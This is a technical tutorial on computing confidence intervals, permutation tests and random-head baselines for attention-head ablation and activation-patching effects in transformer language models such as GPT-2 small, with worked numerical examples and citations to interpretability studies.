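# Confidence intervals and chance baselines for attention-head effects in language models: paired bootstraps, permutation tests and random-pair comparisons

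## What a head effect is and what "chance" can mean

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer of a transformer, the neural network behind nearly all large language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another. To find out which heads a behaviour depends on, researchers in mechanistic interpretability switch a head off or overwrite its output, run the model on a set of prompts, and measure how much its answers change. The average change is the head effect. It is almost never exactly zero, so anyone who reports one has to show that it is larger than chance would produce. "Chance" can mean several things here, and each requires a different calculation.

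### What a head writes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this research). Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth a token's vector equals the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.

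A head works on the stream in three steps. First, it computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j for every position j, where x_j is the stream at that position and W_V is a matrix learned in training. Then, for position i, it forms the weighted sum r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The weights A_ij, called the attention pattern, set how much position i takes from position j. Last, it multiplies r_i by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the stream at position i. The heads in a layer do this independently, and their outputs add up. Some heads have a function that can be described briefly. For example, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2".

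After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

### One prompt pair from the indirect-object task

The standard test case is indirect-object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. A sentence contains two names, one of them twice, and the right continuation is the name that occurs once. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library used in such experiments, includes this prompt pair, that is, two matched prompts that differ in a single feature:

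- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (right answer: Mary)
- Changed prompt: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to" (right answer: John)

The usual measure is the logit difference, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). On the clean prompt it is 3.34. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, the model gives Mary about e^3.34 ≈ 28 times the probability of John. On the changed prompt, where John is the right name, the difference is −3.20. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a part of the model that makes all names more likely at this point. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

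*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the head's output, runs it on the changed prompt, and then runs the changed prompt again with the stored output in place of the head's own. The effect is the logit difference in the patched run minus that in the unpatched changed run. If patching one head raises the logit difference from −3.20 to −1.90, the effect is 1.30. Many papers divide the effect by the gap between the clean and changed runs, which here is 3.34 − (−3.20) = 6.54. They would report 0.20, meaning that patching this head alone closes about a fifth of the gap.

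Copying can also go the other way, from the changed run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Copying clean output into the changed run tests whether a head is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the model needs the head to maintain it. If either of two heads can do the job alone, both heads pass the first test, but neither passes the second.

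Ablation needs no second prompt. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues prefer the mean because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output, and zeroing gave them noisy results. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 study of attention heads in reasoning models, however, reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another, and treats zero ablation as a simple test of how sensitive the model is to losing a head.

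For example, head L9H9 copies the right name to the output. Zeroing it at the last token in TransformerLens lowers the mean logit difference over eight prompts from 3.55 to 2.92, a drop of 0.63. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference was 2.99, nearly five times as much. Later heads change their output in response and compensate for most of the loss. A head effect therefore measures what the model loses after its other parts have adjusted, which can be far less than what the head contributed.

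### From one number to a table

For the statistics, the average of 0.63 is not enough. A researcher has to save one number for each prompt pair i and each head h, the per-pair effect:

d(i,h) = logit difference of the intact model on pair i − logit difference with head h removed

A positive value means that the head supports the right answer. When patching from clean to changed, the effect is instead the patched run minus the changed run, and a positive value means the same thing. Ablation gives a drop for each of the two prompts in a pair, and the researcher must decide how to combine them. The average measures how much the head matters for the task, while the difference measures how much more it matters under one condition than under the other.

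The results form a table with one row per prompt pair and one column per head. These numbers are invented:

| Prompt pair | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Head effect (mean)** | **0.60** | **0.05** | **0.60** |

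Heads A and C have the same head effect, but head A shows an effect on every pair, while head C's mean drops to 0.04 without pair 4. Readers can't see this difference if a paper prints only the bottom row.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) define this effect formally in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They write S(e, x, x_corr) for the effect of a component e on one clean prompt x with its changed partner x_corr, and μ_e for the mean of S over the whole population of such pairs. Their S subtracts the clean run from the patched one, so a helpful head gets a negative score. Nobody can run the whole population, so the mean of a column is an estimate of μ_e. They also say that papers in the field seldom report how uncertain such estimates are.

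### Four statistical terms

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed from the data by a fixed procedure. "95%" means that if a researcher repeatedly drew fresh prompts and applied the procedure, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the population mean. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed heads in GPT-2 small on a word-copying task and selected the five with the largest effects. On 100 prompts not used in the selection, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474.

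A null hypothesis defines "no effect" precisely enough to work out how the statistic would be distributed if the hypothesis were true. This is the null distribution, and the p-value is the share of it that is at least as extreme as the observed value. If p = 0.03, a result at least this extreme would occur three times in a hundred under the null hypothesis. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% probability of being true. A different null hypothesis can give a very different p-value for the same data.

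Shuffling labels is legitimate when they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. Suppose a researcher removes head h and records the damage on a true statement and on its false counterpart. Let d(i,h) be the damage on the true statement in pair i minus the damage on the false one. If truth makes no difference to what the head does, and the two statements differ in nothing else that matters, then swapping the labels "true" and "false" gives data that were just as likely to arise. The swap changes d(i,h) to −d(i,h).

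In the John-and-Mary pair, which version is called "clean" is arbitrary. Zhang and Nanda note that a prompt made by exchanging the names has the same distribution as a fresh clean prompt, and TransformerLens runs every sentence in both versions. Exchangeability therefore holds by construction, and testing it would be pointless. For true and false statements, exchangeability is a claim about the model that may well be wrong, so it is worth testing. It can also be wrong for an uninteresting reason, for example if the false statements contain rarer words, and a small p-value does not show whether the reason is an interesting one.

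### Three sources of chance

Running the same ablation on the same prompt twice gives the same number, apart from rounding, so there is no measurement noise like that of a laboratory instrument. As Méloux and colleagues put it, the effect is exactly computable for a fixed input and a fixed change to it, and becomes a random variable only because the inputs are sampled. Chance enters through what could have been different, which in the table of per-pair effects means the rows, the labels within a row, and the columns.

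The choice of prompts is one source of chance, because another researcher studying the same task would have written different ones. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined how much this matters for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for the circuit in each, and found that even prompts from one source can yield different circuits. Changing the wording had a larger effect. On a task in which GPT-2 small must match a verb to its subject, the circuits for different sentence templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. A paired bootstrap resamples whole prompt pairs from the existing data, so it can simulate the variation between samples from one source but not the effect of a template that is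 missing from the data.

To test a claim about a contrast, such as true versus false or intact versus ablated model, the researcher shuffles the labels, or equivalently flips the signs of the per-pair effects at random. The researcher then checks whether the real labels give a larger result than the shuffled ones.

The five heads were selected, so it matters how their effect compares with that of other heads. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from all 144 and computed each set's mean effect on the same held-out prompts. The middle 90% of these means ran from −0.033 to 0.113, and none reached the selected heads' 0.412, which gives p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001. The paper correctly labels that range "not a CI", because it describes how the effect varies across sets of heads while the prompts stay fixed. The interval from 0.353 to 0.474 describes how the estimate for the five selected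 heads would vary with the prompts. Researchers can make the same comparison for an edge, a connection from an earlier head to a later one, by drawing random pairs of heads.

| Source of chance | Procedure | Question it answers | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts the researcher drew | Paired bootstrap | How far would this head's effect move with other prompts of the same kind? | The head, the labels |
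| Which condition label each prompt carries | Sign or label shuffling | Is the difference between conditions larger than arbitrary labelling would give? | The prompts, the head |
| Which head or edge the researcher picked | Random heads or random pairs of heads | Is the effect larger than that of heads or edges picked blindly? | The prompts, the labels |

The last column shows why one procedure cannot replace another, since no procedure can test what it holds fixed. A bootstrap interval well above zero does not show that a head is special, because ordinary heads have effects too. Huang also drew random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected heads, and the middle 90% of the sets' mean effects lay between 0.001 and 0.098. Nearly every random set did some damage, so with enough prompts, many of them would have a confidence interval that excludes zero.

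Beating random heads also does not make up for having too few prompts. Head C in the invented table would stand out among heads like B, but its larger effect would still come from one sentence. Label shuffling can find no difference between conditions even for a very important head, because a head that the model needs equally for true and false statements has a large ablation effect in both. Even a very small p-value from shuffling does not show how large the effect is, so the confidence interval is needed for that.

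None of the three accounts for the choice of method. Méloux and colleagues distinguish variance, which is sensitivity to the sample of inputs, from robustness, which is sensitivity to the method of intervention. If zero ablation and mean ablation give different effects for a head, adding prompts will measure the difference more precisely but won't remove it.

Published error bands need the same care, because bands that look alike can measure different things. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), the grey bands are centred on the mean over random sets of heads, three sets for one metric and sixteen for another, and their width reflects variation between those sets, not between prompts. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a comparison of human and model reasoning, the 95% intervals are for the average effect of removing random heads over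 several random selections. Averaging over more selections narrows this kind of interval without narrowing the spread of the individual selections, so a chosen set of heads can fall outside the interval and still be unremarkable among random sets.

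## Getting one trustworthy number per prompt pair

Confidence intervals and p-values are computed from the per-pair effects d(i,h), so they can't fix problems in that data. If the code removed something other than head h, adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If many rows of the table repeat the same information, the confidence interval will be too narrow. If the metric is insensitive to the damage caused by removing the head, no later statistic can recover the effect.

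### Removing one head and nothing else

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers per token. The model joins these into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix W_O, a step called the output projection. Before this step, each head has its own slice of 64 numbers. The output also has 768 entries, but each entry mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so no slice of it belongs to a single head.

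For example, suppose head A outputs the single number 1, head B outputs 2, and the projection turns them into (A + B, A − B) = (3, −1). Removing A before the projection gives (2, −2), and removing B gives (1, 1). Zeroing the first entry after the projection gives (0, −1), which matches neither result.

Huang found this mistake while auditing an existing program. The program's hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation, was on the output of the whole attention block. Huang then measured the effects of all 144 heads on the word-copying task, first with the faulty hook and then with a correct one at the projection's input. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists had no heads in common. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads (r = 0.001).

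The faulty hook is hard to notice because it does change the model's output, and ranking the "heads" by effect always puts some at the top. Before the experiment, Huang's program therefore checks that the correct hook zeroes the whole requested slice, that it changes no other entry of the projection's input, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

The definition of a head's effect is also incomplete without the token position at which the head is changed. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words shifted with the letter counts. Zeroing small sets of selected heads at the last token removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift, while zeroing the selected heads only at the letter positions removed at most 5.9%. They had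 selected these heads for their influence at the last token, so the result does not show that earlier positions are unimportant.

In patching, the choice of changed prompt matters as much. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda missed two of the three main name-copying heads when they altered only the second mention of the repeated name. When they altered the two names at the start of the sentence instead, they found all three with almost every technique they tried.

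### Choosing a metric that can register the damage

Accuracy is often the worst measure for single heads, even though it is the most natural measure of performance. GPT-2 small solved none of Huang's 200 small additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.0006, and could still rise or fall.

On the copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time, and the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44. The selected heads' average effect of 0.412 nats would reduce that to about 0.29, which may still be higher than the probability of any other word. An ablation can therefore remove a third of the right word's probability without changing any answers. Larger losses do lower accuracy even when it starts near its ceiling, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider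 it suitable for a final check that the model can still do the task. They advise against using it to rank heads, because it attributes the whole effect to whichever head happens to push an answer over the threshold.

Continuous metrics differ too. Suppose only two answers are possible and a head adds exactly 2 to the logit difference:

| Logit difference without → with the head | Gain in logit difference | Gain in log-probability | Gain in probability | Answer |
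|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → −4 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.016 | stays wrong |
| −1 → 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.46 | becomes right |
| 6 → 8 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | stays right |

The head does the same thing in each row, but only the logit difference gives it the same score. Log-probability measures the head's effect well when the model is unsure or wrong, but barely changes once the right answer is nearly certain. It also cannot distinguish a head that raises Mary's logit from one that raises the logits of all names.

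Probability can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss heads that work against the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's patching experiment on GPT-2 small, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the changed run, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over heads, which put the negative threshold at −0.027. Head L11H10, which works against the right name, scored −0.022 and went undetected, but they found it when they used the logit difference.

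The logit difference can also mislead. In the changed run the model strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model lowers that name's logit and looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at both answers separately. They also suggest computing several metrics, since each takes almost no compute once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

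For answers longer than one token, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in the target answer and subtracts the same sum for an alternative answer. These sums can be wrong if the tokenizer merges the end of the question with the start of the answer, so Huang's program checks every example for such merges and replaces those that have one.

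### Dividing by a small gap

For a single pair, the share of the gap that a patch closes is d(i,h)/g(i), where g(i) is the clean-minus-changed gap for pair i. This share becomes unstable when the model hardly distinguishes the two prompts. In this invented example the third pair has a gap near zero:

| Prompt pair | Effect | Gap | Effect ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
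| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 |

The mean of the last column is 0.80, although the head closes a fifth of the gap on the two pairs with a substantial gap. If the third gap were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the mean would be −0.53. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 0.22 in both cases.

Wu and colleagues found the same instability in scores for whole circuits. The most extreme scores tended to come from prompt pairs on which the full model's output changed little. The researchers attribute these extremes largely to how the score is defined, not to defects in the circuits.

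A guard against division by zero does not help much. The code for *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies the task to a different type of language model, replaces a gap of exactly zero with 1. But it leaves a gap of 0.001 unchanged, and dividing by that gap multiplies the effect by a thousand.

It is safer to keep the raw effects in the table, do the statistics on them, and divide the average effect by the average gap only at the end. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* does this and confirms that the average gap stays positive in every bootstrap resample. Li and colleagues flag any average gap below 0.01 and exclude resamples below that value from the intervals for normalised scores, but keep them in the intervals for raw effects. With a gap of 0.01, even rounding matters, since a numerical discrepancy of 0.002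 in an effect becomes 0.2 after division.

The two ways of averaging also measure different things. The ratio of averages is the share of the total gap that the head accounts for, so pairs with large gaps count for more. The average of the ratios gives every pair equal weight. To use it, a researcher has to exclude pairs whose gaps fall below a cutoff chosen from the unpatched runs.

### Counting independent rows

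The standard error of a mean, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-pair effects, assumes that the n rows are independent, but rows in a prompt set seldom are. The indirect-object prompts, for example, come from only 15 sentence templates (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). If a head matters more in one template than in the others, all rows from that template show larger effects. Rows are also related when several statements test the same fact or when several measurements come from different positions in one document.

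Suppose the n rows fall into groups of m, and any two rows from the same group have correlation r. The sum over one group then has variance ms² + m(m − 1)rs². The first term is the rows' own variance, and the second is what they share. Adding up the independent groups and dividing by n² gives

Var(mean) = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The term in brackets is the variance inflation. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of rows, which is the number of independent rows that would estimate the mean equally well.

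Suppose a test uses 300 prompt pairs, 20 from each of 15 templates, with a within-template correlation of r = 0.3 and a standard deviation of s = 0.5. The variance inflation is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 300 pairs carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.029 and a 95% margin of about ±0.06, but the correct values are 0.075 and ±0.15. A head effect of 0.10 would be indistinguishable from zero with the correct margin, even though the textbook margin would make it look clearly positive.

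Adding more prompts from the same templates barely helps. With 200 pairs per template, the table has 3,000 rows, but the effective number of pairs rises only from 45 to 49, and it cannot exceed 15/0.3 = 50 without new templates.

The correlation r is the share of the variance that lies between groups, and it can differ from head to head. It may be high for templates in a head that responds to wording, and high for facts in a head that looks up facts. Wu and colleagues found such different circuits for different templates that they analyse each template separately when they measure how stable the search is. Their result makes it hard to defend assuming r = 0 for templates.

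A resampling unit is whatever the bootstrap draws as a whole, and it should match the claim. For a claim about the task in general, regardless of how the prompt is worded, the unit is the template, and 15 templates are a small sample. A researcher who limits the claim to these 15 templates can treat them as fixed and draw prompt pairs within each, which gives a narrower interval.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) shows how measurements can far outnumber independent units. Saha Roy looks for the heads that a reasoning model uses to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes, and measures 2,064 choices of a code's first letter and 7,688 choices of later characters, all from 100 reasoning traces. Saha Roy averages within each trace before comparing traces, so a long trace with many codes counts no more than a short one. A little dependence remains because the 100 traces cover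 only 94 notes, but grouping by note would remove it.

### Why repeated runs add nothing

An exact copy of a prompt is the extreme case, r = 1. The variance inflation is then m, so m copies carry only as much information as one row. Three of the letter arrangements that Li and colleagues used allow only one prompt for each combination of letter counts. For these arrangements, their tables hold up to 96 rows per count, all of them runs of the same prompt. A bootstrap over such rows would give an interval of almost zero width, which could be mistaken for high precision. Li and colleagues report an interval only for the arrangement that shuffles the letters, where the prompts differ. They identify duplicates by comparing token sequences and put identical inputs in one unit.

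Duplicates can also arise by accident. Huang's additions use two numbers from 1 to 20, which allows only 400 different questions. If the program draws them independently, a set of 200 will contain about 158 distinct ones.

Another random seed helps only if it changes something relevant, such as which prompts are drawn. Restarting the same calculation adds no information about prompts. Huang repeated each of three full experiments, and the result files were byte-for-byte identical except for the time stamp. This shows that the software is reproducible but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other prompts.

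Some interventions are random, for example when the replacement output comes from a randomly drawn prompt. Li and colleagues repeat each of these interventions 12 times, average the model's output for each example before computing the score, and report the variation between repetitions separately. The repetitions make each example's score more accurate but don't increase the number of examples.

### What to fix before ranking heads

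Miller and colleagues compared the interventions in seven published studies, and no two were the same. They differed in the replacement value, the token positions and the direction of patching, among other things. A researcher who tries several combinations and keeps the one with the clearest ranking has selected the result along with the heads, so the plan has to exist before the first ranking. For a study of true and false statements that tests each fact in four templates, it might read:

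- **Intervention:** replace the head's output with its average over a separate set of statements, before the output projection and at the last token only. Test the hook first.
- **Value per pair:** the drop in logit difference on the true statement minus the drop on the false one, with the right answer's logit first in both cases.
- **Saved data:** both answer logits for every run, with and without the head, so that other metrics remain available later.
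- **Exclusions:** only on the basis of the intact model's output. Dropping pairs because of what happened after the ablation would bias the effect.
- **Scale:** raw logits. Any normalised figure is the average effect divided by the average gap, with a stated minimum for the gap.
- **Resampling unit:** the fact, with all its templates, for a claim limited to those four templates. The table also records the template and flags duplicate prompts.
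- **Split:** all rows of a fact go either to the prompts that select heads or to those that test them, so that no test row is a rewording of a selection row.

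## Putting a confidence interval on a head's effect: the paired bootstrap

Ideally, a researcher would measure how much a head's mean effect depends on the choice of prompts by writing hundreds of new prompt sets and repeating the ablation on each. The bootstrap estimates this with much less work, using the existing table of per-pair effects. It draws rows at random with replacement to make new tables of the same size, and takes the variation of the mean across these tables as the estimate.

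### The procedure

1. Arrange the measurements in a table with one row per resampling unit, here a prompt pair. Each row holds the results for every head and every condition.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, where n is the number of rows in the table. Some rows will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Recompute the final statistic from the drawn rows. If it is a ratio of two averages, recompute both averages.
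4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 10,000 times, and keep all B values.
5. Take the standard deviation of these values as the bootstrap standard error. The range from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile is the simplest 95% interval, known as the percentile interval.

The bootstrap is "paired" because each drawn row includes its results from the intact run, the ablated run and all other heads. Resampling does not rerun the model, so even 10,000 resamples take almost no compute compared with the ablations.

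Suppose a head has these effects on eight prompt pairs:

0.9, 0.4, 0.7, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, −0.2

The mean is 0.4125. One resample might consist of rows 3, 8, 1, 1, 5, 2, 7 and 3, with a mean of 0.5875. Over many resamples the means have a standard deviation of 0.133. If their distribution is roughly normal, the 95% interval is 0.4125 ± 1.96 × 0.133, or about 0.15 to 0.67.

The bootstrap also distinguishes between heads A and C, which have the same mean effect of 0.60 in the invented table at the start. Head A's percentile interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.73, while head C's runs from about 0 to 1.7. Nearly all of head C's effect comes from one prompt pair, which about a third of the resamples leave out.

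### What pairing gains

Some prompts are easy for a model and others hard, with or without the head. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts in the intact model, the same in the ablated model, and a correlation of 0.95 between the two. The variance of the per-pair effect is then

Var(intact − ablated) = 2.0² + 2.0² − 2 × 0.95 × 2.0 × 2.0 = 8 − 7.6 = 0.4

If the researcher ran the intact model on one set of prompts and the ablated model on another, the correlation would be zero and the variance 8. With 100 prompts per condition, the standard error of the mean effect is 0.063 for paired runs and 0.283 for unpaired ones. The unpaired design would need 20 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

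Code that draws separate rows for the intact and ablated runs loses this gain. The estimated effect stays the same, but the interval is about 4.5 times too wide. With equal standard deviations s and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − ρ), so pairing helps more when prompts that score high in one run also score high in the other. At ρ = 0.5, pairing only halves the variance. It may therefore help little when an ablation severely disrupts the model's output, because this can lower ρ.

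### Why eight pairs give too narrow an interval

The usual t interval for the eight effects runs from 0.08 to 0.75, 29% wider than the interval from the normal approximation.

The bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). Resampling treats the sample as if it were the whole population, so it divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1 (Hesterberg, 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). At n = 8 the factor is 0.935, and the standard error is 0.133 instead of 0.142.

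The other is the multiplier of 1.96, which assumes a known standard deviation. Eight values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, 2.36.

Together these shortfalls reduce coverage, the share of repeated experiments whose interval contains the true mean. For normally distributed effects and n = 8, the shorter interval contains the mean about 89% of the time instead of 95%. Hesterberg's figures imply about 85% at n = 5, 90% at n = 10 and 94% at n = 40.

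Raising B does not help, because the extra resamples come from the same eight values and only reduce the randomness from resampling. If the sample contains no prompt on which removing the head improves the answer by a full logit, no resample will contain one either. Hesterberg points out that the percentile interval is better suited to large samples and the classical formulas to small ones, the reverse of how many people use them.

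### Percentile, BCa and bootstrap-t intervals

The percentile interval follows the shape of the bootstrap distribution, so it can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other. However, it corrects only part of the error from skewed data and does not correct for small sample sizes.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, reads its endpoints at adjusted percentiles of the same distribution. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give the percentile for each endpoint as

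Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where z is −1.96 for the lower endpoint and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into the share of the curve below it. The bias correction z₀ depends on how many resampled values fall below the original estimate, and is zero if exactly half do. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. For a mean it is

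a = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)³ / (6 [Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]^(3/2))

If z₀ and a are both zero, BCa reduces to the percentile interval. For the eight effects, z₀ and a are both about −0.02, so the endpoints move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to about the 1.8th and 96.6th.

The correction can be much larger. DiCiccio and Efron bootstrapped a statistic with a strongly skewed distribution, using blood-cell counts from 20 HIV patients. Of 2,000 resampled values, 1,179 fell below the original estimate. The 90% BCa interval ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of those values, or 1.10 to 3.18. The standard formula gave 0.80 to 2.55.

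Bootstrap-t works on a different quantity. For each resample, the researcher computes the mean and its standard error S* and forms

t* = (resampled mean − original mean) / S*

The percentiles of t* then replace the fixed ±2.36 of the ordinary t interval. The interval runs from mean − q₉₇.₅S to mean − q₂.₅S, where S is the standard error of the original sample. The upper percentile sets the lower endpoint because, when the sample mean is too high, the interval must extend further down to include the true mean.

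These are the results for the eight effects. The last row uses a formula for skewed data. Hesterberg found that it agreed closely with bootstrap-t in a large sample, but it is only a rough guide at n = 8. The expanded percentile interval is Hesterberg's correction to the percentile interval, and it moves the endpoints outwards to make up for small n.

| Method | 95% interval | Corrects for small n | Corrects for skew |
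|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with bootstrap standard error | 0.15 to 0.67 | no | no |
| Percentile | 0.15 to 0.66 | no | partly |
| BCa | 0.13 to 0.65 | no | yes |
| Expanded percentile | 0.06 to 0.73 | yes | partly |
| Ordinary t | 0.08 to 0.75 | yes | no |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 0.04 to 0.71 | yes | yes |

BCa moves the interval but hardly widens it, so it does not solve the problem of having eight pairs. DiCiccio and Efron note that its small-sample advantages have been less striking when the general form of the data's distribution is unknown.

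Hesterberg compared several of these methods in simulations. For normal data, the ordinary t and bootstrap-t intervals did very well even in small samples. For exponential data, which have a long right tail, he calculated how many values each method needed for each endpoint to miss the true mean between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time (the target is 2.5%). Bootstrap-t needed about 100 values, the skewness-adjusted t interval 220, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800. Below about 35 values, though, the ordinary t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval.

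Bootstrap-t is therefore the best default for a head's mean effect, and the ordinary t interval is a reasonable fallback when there are few pairs and no extreme values. With hundreds of pairs and mild skew, the choice of interval makes little difference.

Bootstrap intervals need separate care when an ablation study measures accuracy, or the rate at which a model agrees with a user, and that rate is near 0 or 1. In simulations for proportions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) found that the percentile interval's coverage was erratic and often below 95% when the true rate was at least 0.8 and n was below 50. BCa was better but still had trouble at a rate of 0.95 with fewer than 75 cases. Adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling gave acceptable coverage at every sample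 size and rate tested.

As for B, Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use. For a 95% chance that the tail beyond an endpoint holds between 2.25% and 2.75% of the bootstrap distribution, B must satisfy

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025

which gives about 15,000. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used 2,000 paired resamples for the intervals around ablation effects. By the same formula, the tail then holds somewhere between 1.8% and 3.2%. That is accurate enough for an interval far from zero, but two runs with different random seeds could disagree about an interval that barely touches it.

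### Resampling groups of prompts

When several rows share a template or a fact, the bootstrap draws whole groups and keeps all their rows. Suppose the eight effects come from four templates with two rows each:

| Template | Effects | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.15 |

The mean is still 0.4125, but the bootstrap standard error rises from 0.133 to 0.185 because the effect depends mostly on the template. The percentile interval from this group bootstrap runs from 0.04 to 0.73, which excludes zero. This is misleading because, with only four independent units, the interval is too narrow by even more than before. An ordinary t interval on the four template means runs from −0.27 to 1.09, which includes zero.

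Bootstrap-t does not help with so few groups. One resample in 64 consists of the same template drawn four times, which gives a standard error of zero and makes t* impossible to compute. Four templates are too few for a claim about templates in general, whichever interval the researcher chooses.

If a claim covers only these four templates and the bootstrap resamples rows within each, how much too narrow the interval is depends on the number of rows per template, not on the total. Hesterberg describes an extreme case, a survey of welfare fraud by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions that had two people in each stratum (a subgroup sampled separately). Resampling within strata of two multiplies the standard error by √(1/2), which makes it about 29% too small however many strata there are. The same would happen with a hundred templates of two prompts each.

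### Intervals for ratios

A normalised head effect, such as the share of the clean-minus-changed gap that a patch closes, is a ratio of two averages. Both averages come from the same prompts, so both must be recomputed from each resample.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, have an example with three measurements per prompt. They edited the weights of language models to shorten their answers, trained the models further on ordinary data, and measured how much of the shortening survived:

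preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − length after the edit)

Llama-3-8B's answers averaged 129.6 tokens originally, 76.0 after the edit and 64.3 after further training. Preservation, the total reduction divided by the reduction from the edit alone, is 65.3/53.6 = 1.22, which is above 1 because training shortened the answers further. Glass and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, using the same draw for all three versions of the model, and got a 95% interval of 1.11 to 1.42 for this ratio. Separate intervals for the three lengths can't replace this joint calculation, because combining their most extreme endpoints would allow ratios from about 0.77 to 2.11.

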